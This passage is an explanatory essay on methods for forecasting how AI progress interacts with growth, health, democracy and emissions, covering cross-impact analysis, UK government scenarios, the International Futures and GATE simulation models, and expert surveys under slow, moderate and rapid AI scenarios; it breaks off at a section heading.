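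A single correlation between growth and emissions would have left out much of what these experts said. Several thought that fast growth would raise emissions until at least 2050 and then probably lead to rapid, complete decarbonisation. They expected slow growth to reduce emissions but also to weaken climate policy. As a simplification, each future stays at the same percentile of emissions for its income throughout, so a world that emits a lot for its income in 2050 still does in 2250.

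### Adding AI to the sample

Neither forecast includes AI capability as a variable. To add it, a forecaster could draw a path of capability first and let everything else depend on it. If *C* is that path, *G* growth, *N* population and *E* emissions, then

*P(C, G, N, E) = P(C) × P(G | C) × P(N | C, G) × P(E | C, G, N)*

This equation is always true, so the forecaster's assumptions are about which connections to leave out. Rennert and colleagues drew population and growth independently, which replaced *P(N | G)* with *P(N)*. That would be harder to defend if AI were also sampled, because AI that speeds up both medicine and the economy would produce futures with more old people and higher incomes. AI could also raise emissions if data centres burn gas, or lower them if it helps to invent cheaper clean energy.

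When Rennert and colleagues asked experts what would drive high growth, they most often mentioned rapid technological progress, so adding an AI boom to their forecasts could count its effect twice. A better approach is to ask the experts to forecast growth under each path of AI capability, then check that the answers average out to their original forecast. If they don't, either the experts have changed their minds since the interviews in 2019 and 2020, or they hadn't thought much about AI the first time.

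Reweighting also can't create a path that the statistical model never produced. If none of the 2,000 paths contains decades of growth at 10% a year, reweighting can't give that outcome any probability, whatever the experts believe. Rennert and colleagues also removed some paths with extreme long-run growth, because they had no historical precedent and the experts thought them very unlikely. They excluded one growth expert whose answers fell outside the survey's scope because they included events that would end civilisation. These exclusions may be reasonable when the purpose is to price a tonne of carbon, but a forecast of advanced AI would need to include both extreme growth and the end of civilisation, or say that it leaves them out.

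Taking more draws from a model will not produce an outcome that the model rules out. *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions* acknowledges that its model cannot represent countries going back to dirtier technology, for example by replacing nuclear plants with fossil-fuelled ones. Similarly, if AI capability can only rise and spread in a model, none of the draws will include a government banning AI from hospitals.

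The extra questions would also burden the experts. Five quantiles for each of five years and five growth paths already require 125 numbers for one type of emissions. Asking separately about three paths of AI capability would raise that to 375, more than any expert could consider carefully for years as distant as 2300.

### Cross-impact balance analysis

When experts can't give probabilities, they may still be able to say which developments encourage or discourage each other. *Cross-impact balance analysis*, which the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, uses these judgements to find consistent combinations of developments. The analyst lists a few variables and the states each could be in, then scores how each state affects every state of the other variables, usually from −3 (strongly discourages) to +3 (strongly encourages).

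Here is an invented example with three variables. The states on the left are causes and the states along the top are effects.

| | AI: slow | AI: rapid | Health gain: small | Health gain: large | Democracy: stable | Democracy: backsliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI: slow** | | | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| **AI: rapid** | | | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| **Health gain: small** | 0 | 0 | | | −2 | +2 |
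| **Health gain: large** | 0 | 0 | | | +2 | −2 |
| **Democracy: stable** | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |
| **Democracy: backsliding** | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | |

The scores are based on the assumptions that rapid AI progress improves health and puts some strain on democracy, that healthier voters are more content, and that stable democracies are better at delivering medicine and attracting AI investment. A reader could dispute any of these. For each cause, the scores across the states of one variable add up to zero, because making one state more likely must make another less likely.

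To test a combination, the analyst adds up the scores from its three rows. In the combination of rapid AI, a large health gain and stable democracy, rapid AI contributes −1 to "stable" and the health gain contributes +2. The total is +1, compared with −1 for "backsliding", so the other two states support stable democracy. "Rapid" also scores higher for AI, by +1 to −1, and "large" scores higher for health, by +3 to −3. The combination is consistent because each state has the highest score for its variable.

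If backsliding replaces stable democracy, the combination fails the test. AI and health still favour stability over backsliding, by +1 to −1, and backsliding would favour slow AI progress over the rapid progress assumed. Only two of the eight possible combinations pass. One has rapid AI progress, a large health gain and stable democracy, and the other has slow AI progress, a small health gain and backsliding.

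A combination that fails the consistency test can still happen. The test discards the combination of rapid AI progress, a large health gain and backsliding, which had a 3.5% chance in the earlier probability example. Forces that push against an outcome make it less likely or less durable, but countries can remain in unstable arrangements for a long time.

A single judgement can also decide the result. Suppose an expert thinks rapid AI threatens democracy much more seriously and changes the scores in that row from −1 and +1 to −3 and +3. The hopeful combination then fails, because democracy now gets −3 from AI and only +2 from health, leaving the pessimistic combination as the only consistent one.

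### The Polycrisis Core Model

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has applied this method to the whole world. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes 11 variables for the year 2040, including health, conflict, inequality, the economy and the type of government. Each variable has three to five possible states, 45 in total, which makes 4.05 million combinations. To test these combinations, the team scored more than 1,800 influences between states.

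Only 11 of the 4.05 million combinations were fully consistent. Nine are so similar that the team groups them as "Illiberal Decline", a poor, unequal and violent world with authoritarian tendencies. In the most common version, illiberal democracies have low growth, civil or proxy wars and a medium burden of disease. Another consistent combination, "Mad Max", is a general collapse. The last, "Hope", has strong democracy, competent government, relative equality and continuing technological progress.

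Homer-Dixon and colleagues also repaired the inconsistent combinations step by step to see which consistent combination each would become. More than three million ended up in Illiberal Decline, about half a million in Mad Max and about ten thousand in Hope. These counts depend partly on how finely the team divided each variable, so they can't be read directly as probabilities, although the team does describe the consistent combinations as the world's most probable futures. If the team split "low growth" into two nearly identical states, there would be 4.86 million combinations, and more of them would have low growth, even though the team's beliefs about the world hadn't changed.

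The scores are hard to interpret. In this model, a higher number means that the team is more confident about an influence, but the calculation adds the numbers as if they measured its strength. A weak influence that everyone agrees on can therefore outweigh a strong but uncertain one. A zero can mean that there is no influence, that opposing influences cancel out, or that the team doesn't know.

The team admits that its members' values affect their judgements, and it plans to publish the scores so that anyone can change them and rerun the model. It also expects errors to be mostly unbiased and to cancel out. This may be true for a large group of similar combinations, but it is less reassuring for Hope, a single combination that might disappear if a few scores changed, as in the three-variable example.

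The model has no variable for AI. Its closest variable is information technology, whose rollout can be limited, managed or unmanaged, so it doesn't represent how capable AI becomes. Adding a variable for AI capability with three states would triple the number of combinations to about 12 million and require 270 new judgements. The test would still identify stable outcomes, but a world in the middle of rapid technological change may not be stable in 2040.

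### Scenarios for governments

The British government's AI scenarios cover fewer variables and do not use a formula. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, updates scenarios that the office wrote in 2023 to help departments test their policies. It uses a scale from 1 to 5 to describe each of six "critical uncertainties": AI capability, the distribution of AI and access to it, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

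In 2023 the office used only five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gives 2⁵ or 32 combinations. It compared the outcomes in pairs and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes a quarter of the 32. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

Checking outcomes in pairs can miss a conflict among three. Any two of a close international race, strict safety testing and very fast deployment might be compatible, but all three together are hard to imagine. Because the experts voted for diverse and informative scenarios, they may also have passed over the most likely ones.

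For the 2026 update, the office separated labour displacement from adoption, rewrote all of its scenarios and replaced one of them. The five scenarios are now grouped into three trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off.

| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
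| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 for capability still means better AI than today's. The most useful comparison is between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which a forecast of AI capability could not distinguish because they have the same capability score. In both, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment is stable and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, firms replace their staff, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Consumers then spend less and profits go abroad, so British growth falls.

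The table also lacks a scenario in which a country has excellent AI that few organisations use. All three scenarios with capability of 3 or more have adoption of 4 or 5. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI would lead to more adoption, and that laws, culture or limited access could prevent this. Given how long earlier technologies took to spread, a department should probably write the missing scenario itself.

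The office discusses how each uncertainty could affect the others, and the effect could often go in either direction. Rapid gains in capability might start an arms race or frighten governments into cooperating. In Augmented Growth, dangerous AI incidents lead to better safety research and shared international standards. The same incidents could plausibly have led to mutual accusations, so the scenario depends on a political choice that the scores don't show. The scenarios also leave out new British government policies, which makes sense for testing policies but means that none of them describes what the office expects to happen.

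Departments can adapt the scenarios to their own work. The Department of Health and Social Care kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and assumed high AI capability from the start. It wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI, and whether Britain would benefit from it. Those are sensible questions for a health department, but a plan tested only against these three scenarios could fail if AI progress slows and doesn't produce the expected savings.

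The International Monetary Fund also hosted a workshop and scenario exercise on AI in December 2025. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from them. The exercise dealt with the world economy and financial system, a narrower range of topics than the British scenarios cover.

### Coherent stories and false confidence

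Writing a full scenario can expose conflicts between trends that forecasters working on each one separately might miss. In the 2023 version of the scenario now called Transformation Economy, AI disrupted the workforce although adoption was only 3 out of 5. The Government Office for Science later raised adoption to 5, because many firms would have to use AI before it could displace workers on that scale.

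But the details that make a scenario coherent can also make it seem more likely than it is. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

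People can make the same mistake with stories about AI. "AI advances rapidly, cures arrive, and a grateful public lets the government stay in power too long" is easier to picture than "democracy weakens". In the invented example, rapid AI progress, cures and backsliding together have a probability of 3.5%, while backsliding for any reason has a probability of 9%. Someone who found the story convincing might prepare for it and overlook most of the ways democracy could fail. *AI 2027*, with its named companies and dated events, carries the same risk for readers who remember the plot and forget its caveats.

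People also assign probabilities to scenarios that were published without them. Rennert and colleagues recount that the US government based its earlier estimates of the cost of carbon on five scenarios of population, economic growth and emissions from a modelling exercise. Because the scenarios had no probabilities attached, the government counted each as equally likely. Only one of the five included future climate policy, so the selection of scenarios gave such policy a one-in-five chance.

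A reader who treated the five British scenarios as equally likely would give Take-Off a 20% chance and AI that at least matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030 a 60% chance. Those numbers would come entirely from the office's decision to write two scenarios for each of the first two trajectories and one for the third.

Forecasters can avoid some of this by drawing thousands of futures from a joint distribution before writing any stories. They could then sort the futures into groups, write a story for each group, and publish the group's share of the draws. The shares would be only as good as the assumptions behind the draws. But readers would learn, for example, that the story about medical miracles and failing democracy represents about 43 in every thousand futures under those assumptions.

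## Simulation models that calculate several trends at once

In a simulation model, equations determine which trends go together. A forecaster supplies starting values and rules, and a computer calculates the results one year at a time. More schooling might lead to fewer births a few years later, then to higher incomes, and eventually to more tax revenue to spend on schools.

International Futures, a simulation model from the University of Denver, covers population, health, the economy, government and much else for almost every country. The team that added an AI forecast in 2017 did not connect it to the rest of the model. Epoch AI's GATE model covers little besides AI and the world economy, but it calculates how each affects the other.

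### From schooling to births, growth and government

Barry Hughes, a professor at the University of Denver, created International Futures (IFs), a simulation model that anyone can download and change. *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact* (Scott, Solórzano and colleagues, 2017) describes a version with 186 countries and 12 linked systems, including demographics, health, education, energy and international politics. According to the Pardee Center's *IFs Methodology*, the current version has 188 countries and runs in one-year steps from 2022 to 2100 and beyond, and the model "does not predict a single future".

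If a country keeps more children in school, the average adult has more schooling after some years, which lowers the number of children per woman in the model. Infant mortality and contraceptive use also affect that number, and the model estimates contraceptive use from income. It calculates births by multiplying the number of women in each age group by that group's birth rate. The babies then move up through the age groups and become pupils, workers and pensioners.

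Schooling affects economic growth through productivity. In simplified form,

*effect on productivity growth = (actual years of schooling − years expected at that income) × effect per year*

Suppose adults in a country average 9 years of schooling, when its income would suggest 8, and each extra year adds 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth (invented numbers). Output would be about 5% higher after 25 years. But the schooling expected at the country's income rises as it gets richer, so the advantage disappears unless actual schooling stays above that level. Health enters the model in a similar way, with life expectancy, childhood stunting and disability affecting productivity.

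More schooling also reduces the share of people in informal jobs, which are hard to tax, so tax revenue rises and the government can spend more on schools and clinics. Lower birth rates eventually reduce the share of young adults in the population, which lowers the risk of internal conflict in the model. Conflict and corruption both reduce productivity growth, so better government makes the country richer, which in turn increases schooling.

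A forecaster who changes school attendance in one of these models gets matching changes in births, income and public spending without estimating each one. The quality of the result depends on the model's hundreds of rules, some of which come from comparing rich and poor countries at a single point in time. Such comparisons can mislead, as they did for income and democracy.

Some trends also come from outside the model. International Futures takes migration from other organisations' projections. In one recent application, unemployment settles at a fixed long-run rate over a set number of years. This is reasonable for studying ordinary development, but it would hide mass unemployment caused by AI, because the rate would return to that level whatever happened to the demand for workers.

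The model's baseline, called the Current Path, continues present policies and conditions. Scott and colleagues say it assumes no major paradigm shifts, drastic policy changes or unlikely events with large effects. Rapid AI progress could easily involve all of these, so a forecaster who wants to study it has to add it to the baseline.

### Six scores and a machine IQ

Scott and colleagues added AI to the model as six indices, each running from 0 (no development) to 10 (full development). Because no standard dataset of AI progress existed, they chose the starting scores and growth rates themselves, using test results, market sizes and research activity as evidence.

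| Index | Score in 2015 | What a score of 10 means |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 | Learns almost any task as well as a person, from much less data than in 2015 |
| Computer vision | 3 | Sees as well as a person and is not easily fooled |
| Natural language processing | 2 | Transcribes and translates at about human accuracy and can hold complex conversations |
| Internet of Things | 2 | Smart homes and cities are normal in developed urban areas, and privacy worries are settled |
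| Robotics | 1 | Performs a wide range of tasks without training for them |
| Reasoning | 1 | Matches people in reasoning, planning and decision-making |

(One heading in the paper gives robotics a 2, but the table and the text give it a 1.)

General AI appears in the model when reasoning reaches 5 out of 10 and the other five indices reach 10. The threshold for reasoning is lower because Scott and colleagues expected it to improve most slowly, and they treat a score of 5 as enough for a basic general intelligence. A seventh index, machine IQ, is then about 60, a level meant to resemble that of a person with very low intelligence. It rises towards 200 as reasoning rises from 5 to 10, and a machine IQ between 180 and 200 counts as superintelligence.

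In the Current Path, general AI arrives in about 2040. Machine IQ reaches the human average between 2046 and 2050. It then rises to 144 in about 2056 and roughly 180 by 2090. The paper also includes two pairs of faster and slower scenarios. One pair changes both the speed of progress and the level AI eventually reaches, and the other changes only the speed.

| Scenario | General AI | Superintelligence | Machine IQ in 2100 |
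|---|---|---|---|
| Current Path | About 2040 | About 2090 | About 180 |
| Accelerated, higher final level | About 2030 | Mid-century | About 350 |
| Stalled, lower final level | About 2051 | Not this century | 90 to 100 |
| Accelerated, same final level | 2035 to 2038 | Mid-century | About 180 |
| Stalled, same final level | The 2060s | Not this century | About 150 |

The results do not quite follow the stated rule. Language and robotics reach scores of 9 or 10 only around 2050, so general AI should not appear before then, yet the paper dates it to 2040. The reasoning score alone seems to set the date. Both Stalled scenarios halve the pace of progress, but only one gives the date this implies. The other gives 2051, although halving the pace from 2015 onwards would turn a 25-year wait into a 50-year one and move general AI from 2040 to 2065.

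The forecast date for general AI depends heavily on a single judgement, the score given to reasoning in 2015. Reasoning must grow by about 6.6% a year on average to rise from 1 to 5 in 25 years. If the team had given it a 2 in 2015, the same growth would have brought general AI in about 2029, 11 years earlier. No test in 2015 could have distinguished a 1 from a 2, because the paper defines a score of 10 much more clearly than the scores near the bottom.

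The Internet of Things index mixes AI capability with its diffusion, because a score of 10 requires cities to install sensors and governments to settle rules on privacy. Taken literally, the rule would delay the arrival of general AI until enough cities had installed road sensors.

IQ is also an awkward scale for machines. It ranks people against one another, so a score of 120 does not mean twice the intelligence of 60. Scores of 180 to 200 are close to the highest that people have reported. Scott and colleagues quote the usual definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, but their threshold is closer to the level of a very clever person.

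They expected a feedback loop in which general AI would attract investment and speed up research, leading to superintelligence. Yet machine IQ gains about 44 points in the eight years after it reaches the human average and only 36 in the next 34, because the index levels off near its maximum. They also describe their forecast as generally in line with a survey in which AI researchers gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow general AI within 30 years, although it takes about 50 years in the Current Path.

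### The missing connections

In the 2017 version, AI has no effect on anything else in the model. Life expectancy, income and the risk of war would be the same whether machine IQ in 2100 was 100 or 350. The rest of the model does not affect the AI scores either, so general AI arrives on the same date whether the world cuts its research budget or doubles it.

Scott and colleagues proposed that later work add connections to productivity, labour and international trade. They suggested that AI might reduce trade by making it cheaper to produce goods near customers and by helping countries replace imported oil with their own renewable energy. Each connection would use an elasticity that users could adjust. An elasticity measures how much one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

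Choosing those numbers would be most of the work. To take two invented values, if the elasticity of productivity with respect to machine IQ were 0.1, doubling machine IQ from 60 to 120 would raise productivity by 7%, while an elasticity of 0.5 would raise it by 41%. The studies that Scott and colleagues cite would not show which elasticity to use. One consultancy's forecast of how much AI would raise labour productivity by 2035 ranged from 11% in Spain to 37% in Sweden.

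More recent versions do not appear to link the AI scores to productivity. In a version that uses the UN's 2024 population data, the influences on productivity include research spending, trade openness and the share of students in science and engineering, but not the AI scores. Users can still raise productivity growth by hand to see how a richer world would affect births, health and government, but they have to decide for themselves how much richer AI would make it.

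### GATE's loop from investment to automation

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, makes that estimate inside the model. Epoch AI describes the model's core as an "automation feedback loop". Investment pays for computing power, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the equations and default values for each step.

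They measure AI resources in *effective compute*, the number of calculations that the world's AI chips can perform in a year, adjusted for how efficiently software uses them. If a new training method gets the same result from half as many calculations, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Its yearly change is

*change in C = s × C − 0.3 × C + I × H × S*

Here *C* is effective compute, *s* is the growth rate of software efficiency, *I* is investment in new chips, *H* is the number of calculations per year that a dollar of chips provides, and *S* is software efficiency. The 0.3 is the share of computing capacity lost each year as chips fail or become obsolete. Software efficiency starts out growing at 70% a year, so effective compute would at first grow at 40% a year even if nobody bought new chips. Unlike better hardware, which helps only the chips that people buy later, better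 software improves every chip already in use.

In the model, research improves both hardware and software, but with sharply diminishing returns. At the default settings, doubling research spending makes software improve only 10% faster, and each doubling of software efficiency slows further improvement by about a fifth. Progress also slows as it approaches a ceiling. The paper gives the ceiling for software as a 10,000-fold gain in one part and a 100,000-fold gain in another.

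#### The price of building quickly

Chip factories take about two years to build, and they need specialised machines that few companies make. Erdil and colleagues represent these bottlenecks with *adjustment costs*, which rise steeply when the world tries to add a lot of computing power in one year. At the default values, the formula simplifies to

*cost = ((1 + 2g)⁴ − 1) / 8*

where *g* is the computing power added in a year as a share of the existing stock. A cost of 1 is what it would take to buy the entire existing stock at normal prices.

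| Computing power added in a year | Cost at normal prices | Cost in GATE | Price increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the stock | 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.3-fold |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.8-fold |
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 10-fold |
| 200% | 2 | 78 | 39-fold |

In the model by Erdil and colleagues, doubling the stock of AI chips in a single year makes them cost ten times the normal price. Ordinary capital, such as offices and lorries, becomes only 1.5 times as expensive when its stock doubles that quickly. Erdil and colleagues have little data on how much a rush to build AI chips would raise their price, and they chose how steeply it rises largely by judgement.

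#### From compute to tasks

In GATE, effective compute can be used to train new AI systems or run existing ones. A system's capability depends mainly on the compute used to train it, but it can also do harder tasks by using more compute while it runs, as a chess program plays better when it searches further ahead. At the default values, this extra running compute can make a system as capable as one trained with up to about 316 times as much compute.

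The share of tasks that AI can do starts at 10% and stays there until capability reaches a threshold. After that it follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With rounded default values,

*share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (c − 30.5) / 6*

where *c* is the number of powers of ten in the system's capability, so that *c* is 32 for a system equivalent to 10³² calculations of training. AI can do every task when *c* reaches 36.5, and each tenfold increase on the way adds 15 percentage points. The figure of 36.5 comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report and is extremely uncertain. GATE's users can set it anywhere from 33 to 41, a range of a hundred million to one.

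The amount of work AI can do depends on the compute available to run it as well as on its capability. Erdil and colleagues convert this compute into "digital workers". At the default values, replacing one person takes 10¹⁵ calculations a year for the easiest tasks and 10²⁴ for the hardest. The simulation starts with 10²⁸ calculations a year available for running AI. Even if a system could already do the hardest tasks, that would support only 10,000 digital workers on them, compared with 3.6 billion human workers worldwide.

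#### Output and reinvestment

Output in GATE depends on labour and capital:

*Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35*

*Y* is world output, *T* is the combined work of people and digital workers, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and *A* is the general level of technology, which stays constant. The tasks in *T* combine through the bottleneck formula, with an elasticity of about 0.6. With capital unchanged, an unlimited supply of digital workers in half of all tasks would double output if nobody changed jobs. If the displaced workers all moved to the other half of tasks, output would rise to 3.1 times its original level. GATE assumes by default that displaced workers move immediately and need no retraining.

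The last step is to decide how much to reinvest. In GATE, which has no companies or governments, a single imaginary planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner wants to make the population as well off as possible over the long run and, in the basic version, knows exactly how AI will develop. The computer starts with a guess at the planner's decisions for the next 160 years and adjusts them until further changes hardly improve the result.

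### Following one change through the loop

Suppose full automation needs 10³⁴·⁵ calculations, 100 times fewer than the 10³⁶·⁵ that Erdil and colleagues assumed. The threshold at which AI starts taking on new tasks also moves, because GATE sets it in proportion to the distance between today's systems and full automation. The table compares the results for a system with a capability of 10³² under both assumptions, using the formulas above, with capital held constant and the other settings at their defaults.

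| | Full automation at 10³⁶·⁵ | Full automation at 10³⁴·⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Capability at which AI takes on new tasks | 10³⁰·⁶ | 10²⁹·⁷ |
| Share of tasks the system can do | 32% | 54% |
| Largest possible increase in output | 1.9-fold | 3.5-fold |
| One-fifth of that output | $41 trillion | $78 trillion |

The largest possible increase assumes that digital workers are unlimited in the automated tasks and that people can move freely to the other tasks. If the planner invests a fifth of output in AI in both cases, investment in the next round is almost twice as large when automation is easier.

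Because of adjustment costs, doubling investment in chips less than doubles the number added. If the planner was already adding 50% to the stock each year, doubling the spending raises that to only 68%. Doubling spending on software research makes software improve only 10% faster. These diminishing returns keep one favourable change from immediately producing unlimited growth.

However, the next tenfold increase in capability also adds 19 percentage points to the share of automated tasks instead of 15. The planner can see these gains coming, so it starts investing before they arrive. A conditional forecast that took AI capability as given would include the higher output in the third row of the table, but not the extra investment or the further capability it pays for.

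### What the default settings produce

With the default settings, GATE immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* calls this prediction unrealistic. The default value for actual investment in AI compute at the start of the simulation is $200 billion a year, about a hundredth as much. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best level of investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the total planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project.

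The economists' podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* highlights another result of the default scenario, 23% growth in the world economy in 2027. At that rate, the economy would double in less than three and a half years. World growth has usually been around 3% a year.

Epoch AI explains the enormous investment mostly by the value of automating labor. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all of their work would capture much of that value. The first gains are also very close under the default values. If the planner used all of the 10²⁸ calculations available in the first year for training, the resulting system could reach a capability of about 10³⁰·⁵ by using more compute while it runs. New automation begins at roughly that level, so a planner who knows the future has a strong reason to invest immediately.

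Real investors don't know the future, and they keep only part of the benefits of their research. GATE has optional settings for both. One makes the planner underestimate the returns to research and so spend less on it. The planner never revises its plan, even when research yields more than expected.

The other setting makes the planner unsure whether automation will continue. The planner considers several possible curves, all identical at first, most of which level off before AI can do every task. As AI improves, it rules out the curves that have levelled off. The true curve always leads to full automation, so the planner's doubts can delay investment but never turn out to be right. A user who thinks AI will stall at 60% of tasks cannot use this setting to test that view.

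### What GATE leaves out

Erdil and colleagues list many limitations of GATE, and these do not all bias its results in the same direction. The model holds the general level of technology constant, so AI cannot invent better batteries or crops, which makes growth too slow. It also assumes that software can replace people at any task without extra equipment, which makes growth too fast. Replacing bricklayers, for example, would require building robots.

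The model also leaves out data, which AI developers may run short of, especially for physical work. It assumes that larger training runs can always be spread across more chips, but delays in moving data between chips could severely limit runs somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ calculations. If training runs stopped growing at 10²⁸, a 10,000-fold gain from software and a 316-fold gain from longer running times would bring capability to 10³⁴·⁵, enough for about 70% of tasks on the default curve. The remaining tasks would hold back the economy, so the result would be very different from full automation.

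GATE does not allow for new kinds of work or distinguish manual from mental tasks. It also leaves out wages, prices and interest rates, which forecasters would find useful. For example, investors who expected growth of 23% would probably demand much higher interest rates today, and anyone could check whether they do.

The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that GATE ignores regulatory, legal and social frictions and so misses the most interesting questions, particularly what to expect if AI does not take off. This is a strong objection for anyone forecasting society, because GATE includes adjustment costs that slow the purchase of chips but no legal limits that delay the use of AI in places such as hospitals and courts. Once a system can do a task and there is enough compute to run it, the model's planner can use it everywhere at once. GATE therefore includes almost none of the gradual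 diffusion that occurs as organisations learn to use a technology. Erdil and colleagues suggest that future versions could add rules that keep AI out of some occupations, such as judging.

GATE also becomes less useful as the simulated economy approaches full automation. In the model, training is valuable mainly because it lets AI do more of the tasks that people do now. Once AI can do all of them, training compute falls to zero, even though more capable systems might do valuable things that no person can.

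GATE omits several of the trends in a joint forecast. Its labour force grows at a fixed 0.25% a year, so an AI system that cured heart disease would not change the number of people alive in the model. The model has no elections, governments or wars. It also treats the world as a single $110 trillion economy, so it can't show the United States pulling ahead of China, or Nigeria adopting AI later than Norway.

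### Covering more systems or closing the loop

The obvious remedy would be to build GATE's loop into a model as broad as International Futures, but one obstacle is the amount of computation required. GATE's planner sets five independent values for each of 160 years, so the computer has to find the best combination of 800 numbers. Giving each of 186 countries its own planner would raise the total to about 149,000 numbers, and each country's best plan would depend on the others' plans.

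International Futures avoids this problem because its households, companies and governments hardly look ahead. They react to current prices, debts and stocks, so the model can be calculated one year at a time. This makes room for many systems, and short-sighted behaviour may be more realistic than perfect foresight. But much of today's spending on AI is based on expectations of what AI will be able to do in several years, and people who only react to the present would never spend money for that reason.

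A forecaster could instead run the models separately, taking economic growth from GATE and entering it in International Futures as faster productivity growth. The rules in International Futures would then be applied to changes far outside the historical experience they are based on. For example, the model gradually shifts the ages at which women have children towards the pattern of rich countries as income per person approaches $45,000. If income per person started at $20,000 and grew by 23% a year, it would reach that level in four years, and the ages would shift as much in that time as they usually do over a generation. The number of children per woman would change more slowly, because it also depends on adults' schooling, which takes decades to rise. The forecast would therefore combine the childbearing ages of a rich country with the family sizes of a poorer one.

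Results from International Futures also wouldn't feed back into GATE. If International Futures projected conflict spreading in countries that make chips, GATE's projected investment would stay the same. The forecaster would have to notice the conflict, guess how much it reduces the supply of chips, change GATE's settings and run both models again, repeating this until the results stopped changing. Each round would rely on the forecaster's assumption about how chip supply responds to conflict, which neither model contains.

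## Expert panels that forecast outcomes under different rates of AI progress

Experts can consider chip supply, family size and war together without an equation for any of them. Surveys of experts can therefore cover outcomes that GATE leaves out. They can also link those outcomes to AI, which the 2017 version of International Futures did not do. However, nobody can inspect how a respondent turns assumptions about AI progress into a forecast, and the written reasons seldom explain why someone answered 95 years rather than 91.

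Two related projects have collected detailed forecasts of outcomes under different rates of AI progress. Karger and colleagues ran a single survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The other project, LEAP, surveys the same people every month for three years, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported its first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Karger is an author of both papers, and both projects use slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, so agreement between their results is only weak confirmation of either.

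### What respondents read, and who they were

Respondents to the single survey began with three descriptions of what AI can do by the end of 2030. In shortened form, they are:

| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes |
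| Moderate | Does almost all such jobs that take five days | Automated laboratories rapidly improve solar cells | Wash dishes as fast as people |
| Rapid | Outdoes every freelance software engineer | Does years of research in months or days | Help in any home or factory |

Each description combines software and robots, so a respondent who expects highly capable software but clumsy robots has to pick the nearest match. Karger and colleagues report that respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so by expecting software to be more advanced than robots. This could affect the forecasts considerably, because without capable robots, people would still have to do many of the jobs that limit growth.

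Respondents gave each scenario a probability and then forecast each main outcome four times, once overall and once for each scenario. For some outcomes, they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, but only for the overall and rapid-progress forecasts. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

The average economist gave rapid progress a probability of 14.0%. The average was 16.1% for AI experts (people who work at AI companies or on AI policy), 12.6% for superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 18.1% for the general public. These figures are not quite beliefs about AI, because the question was which scenario a panel of experts would pick as the best match. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects the panel to misjudge it one time in ten in either direction. The correct answer to the question is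 then

*0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18*

which is almost double the person's real estimate. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its own report after readers raised this problem.

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey. Removing people who did not meet their criteria left 69 economists and 52 AI experts. The sample also included 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Giving more weight to the under-represented groups changed the results little. But people willing to spend eight hours on such a survey may well be unusually interested in AI, and weighting by age or continent can't correct for that.

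The team also checked each person's answers for coherence. A respondent's scenario probabilities had to add up to one, and the overall forecast had to be compatible with the forecasts for the three scenarios. The team wrote to people whose answers failed, let them revise, and removed some of the forecasts that they left unchanged. The economists' combined answers pass the same kind of test. They expected US growth from 2025 to 2029 to average 2.0% a year under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid, and weighting these medians by the average probabilities gives

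*0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47*

Their overall forecast was 2.5%.

### Growth, work and wealth in 2050

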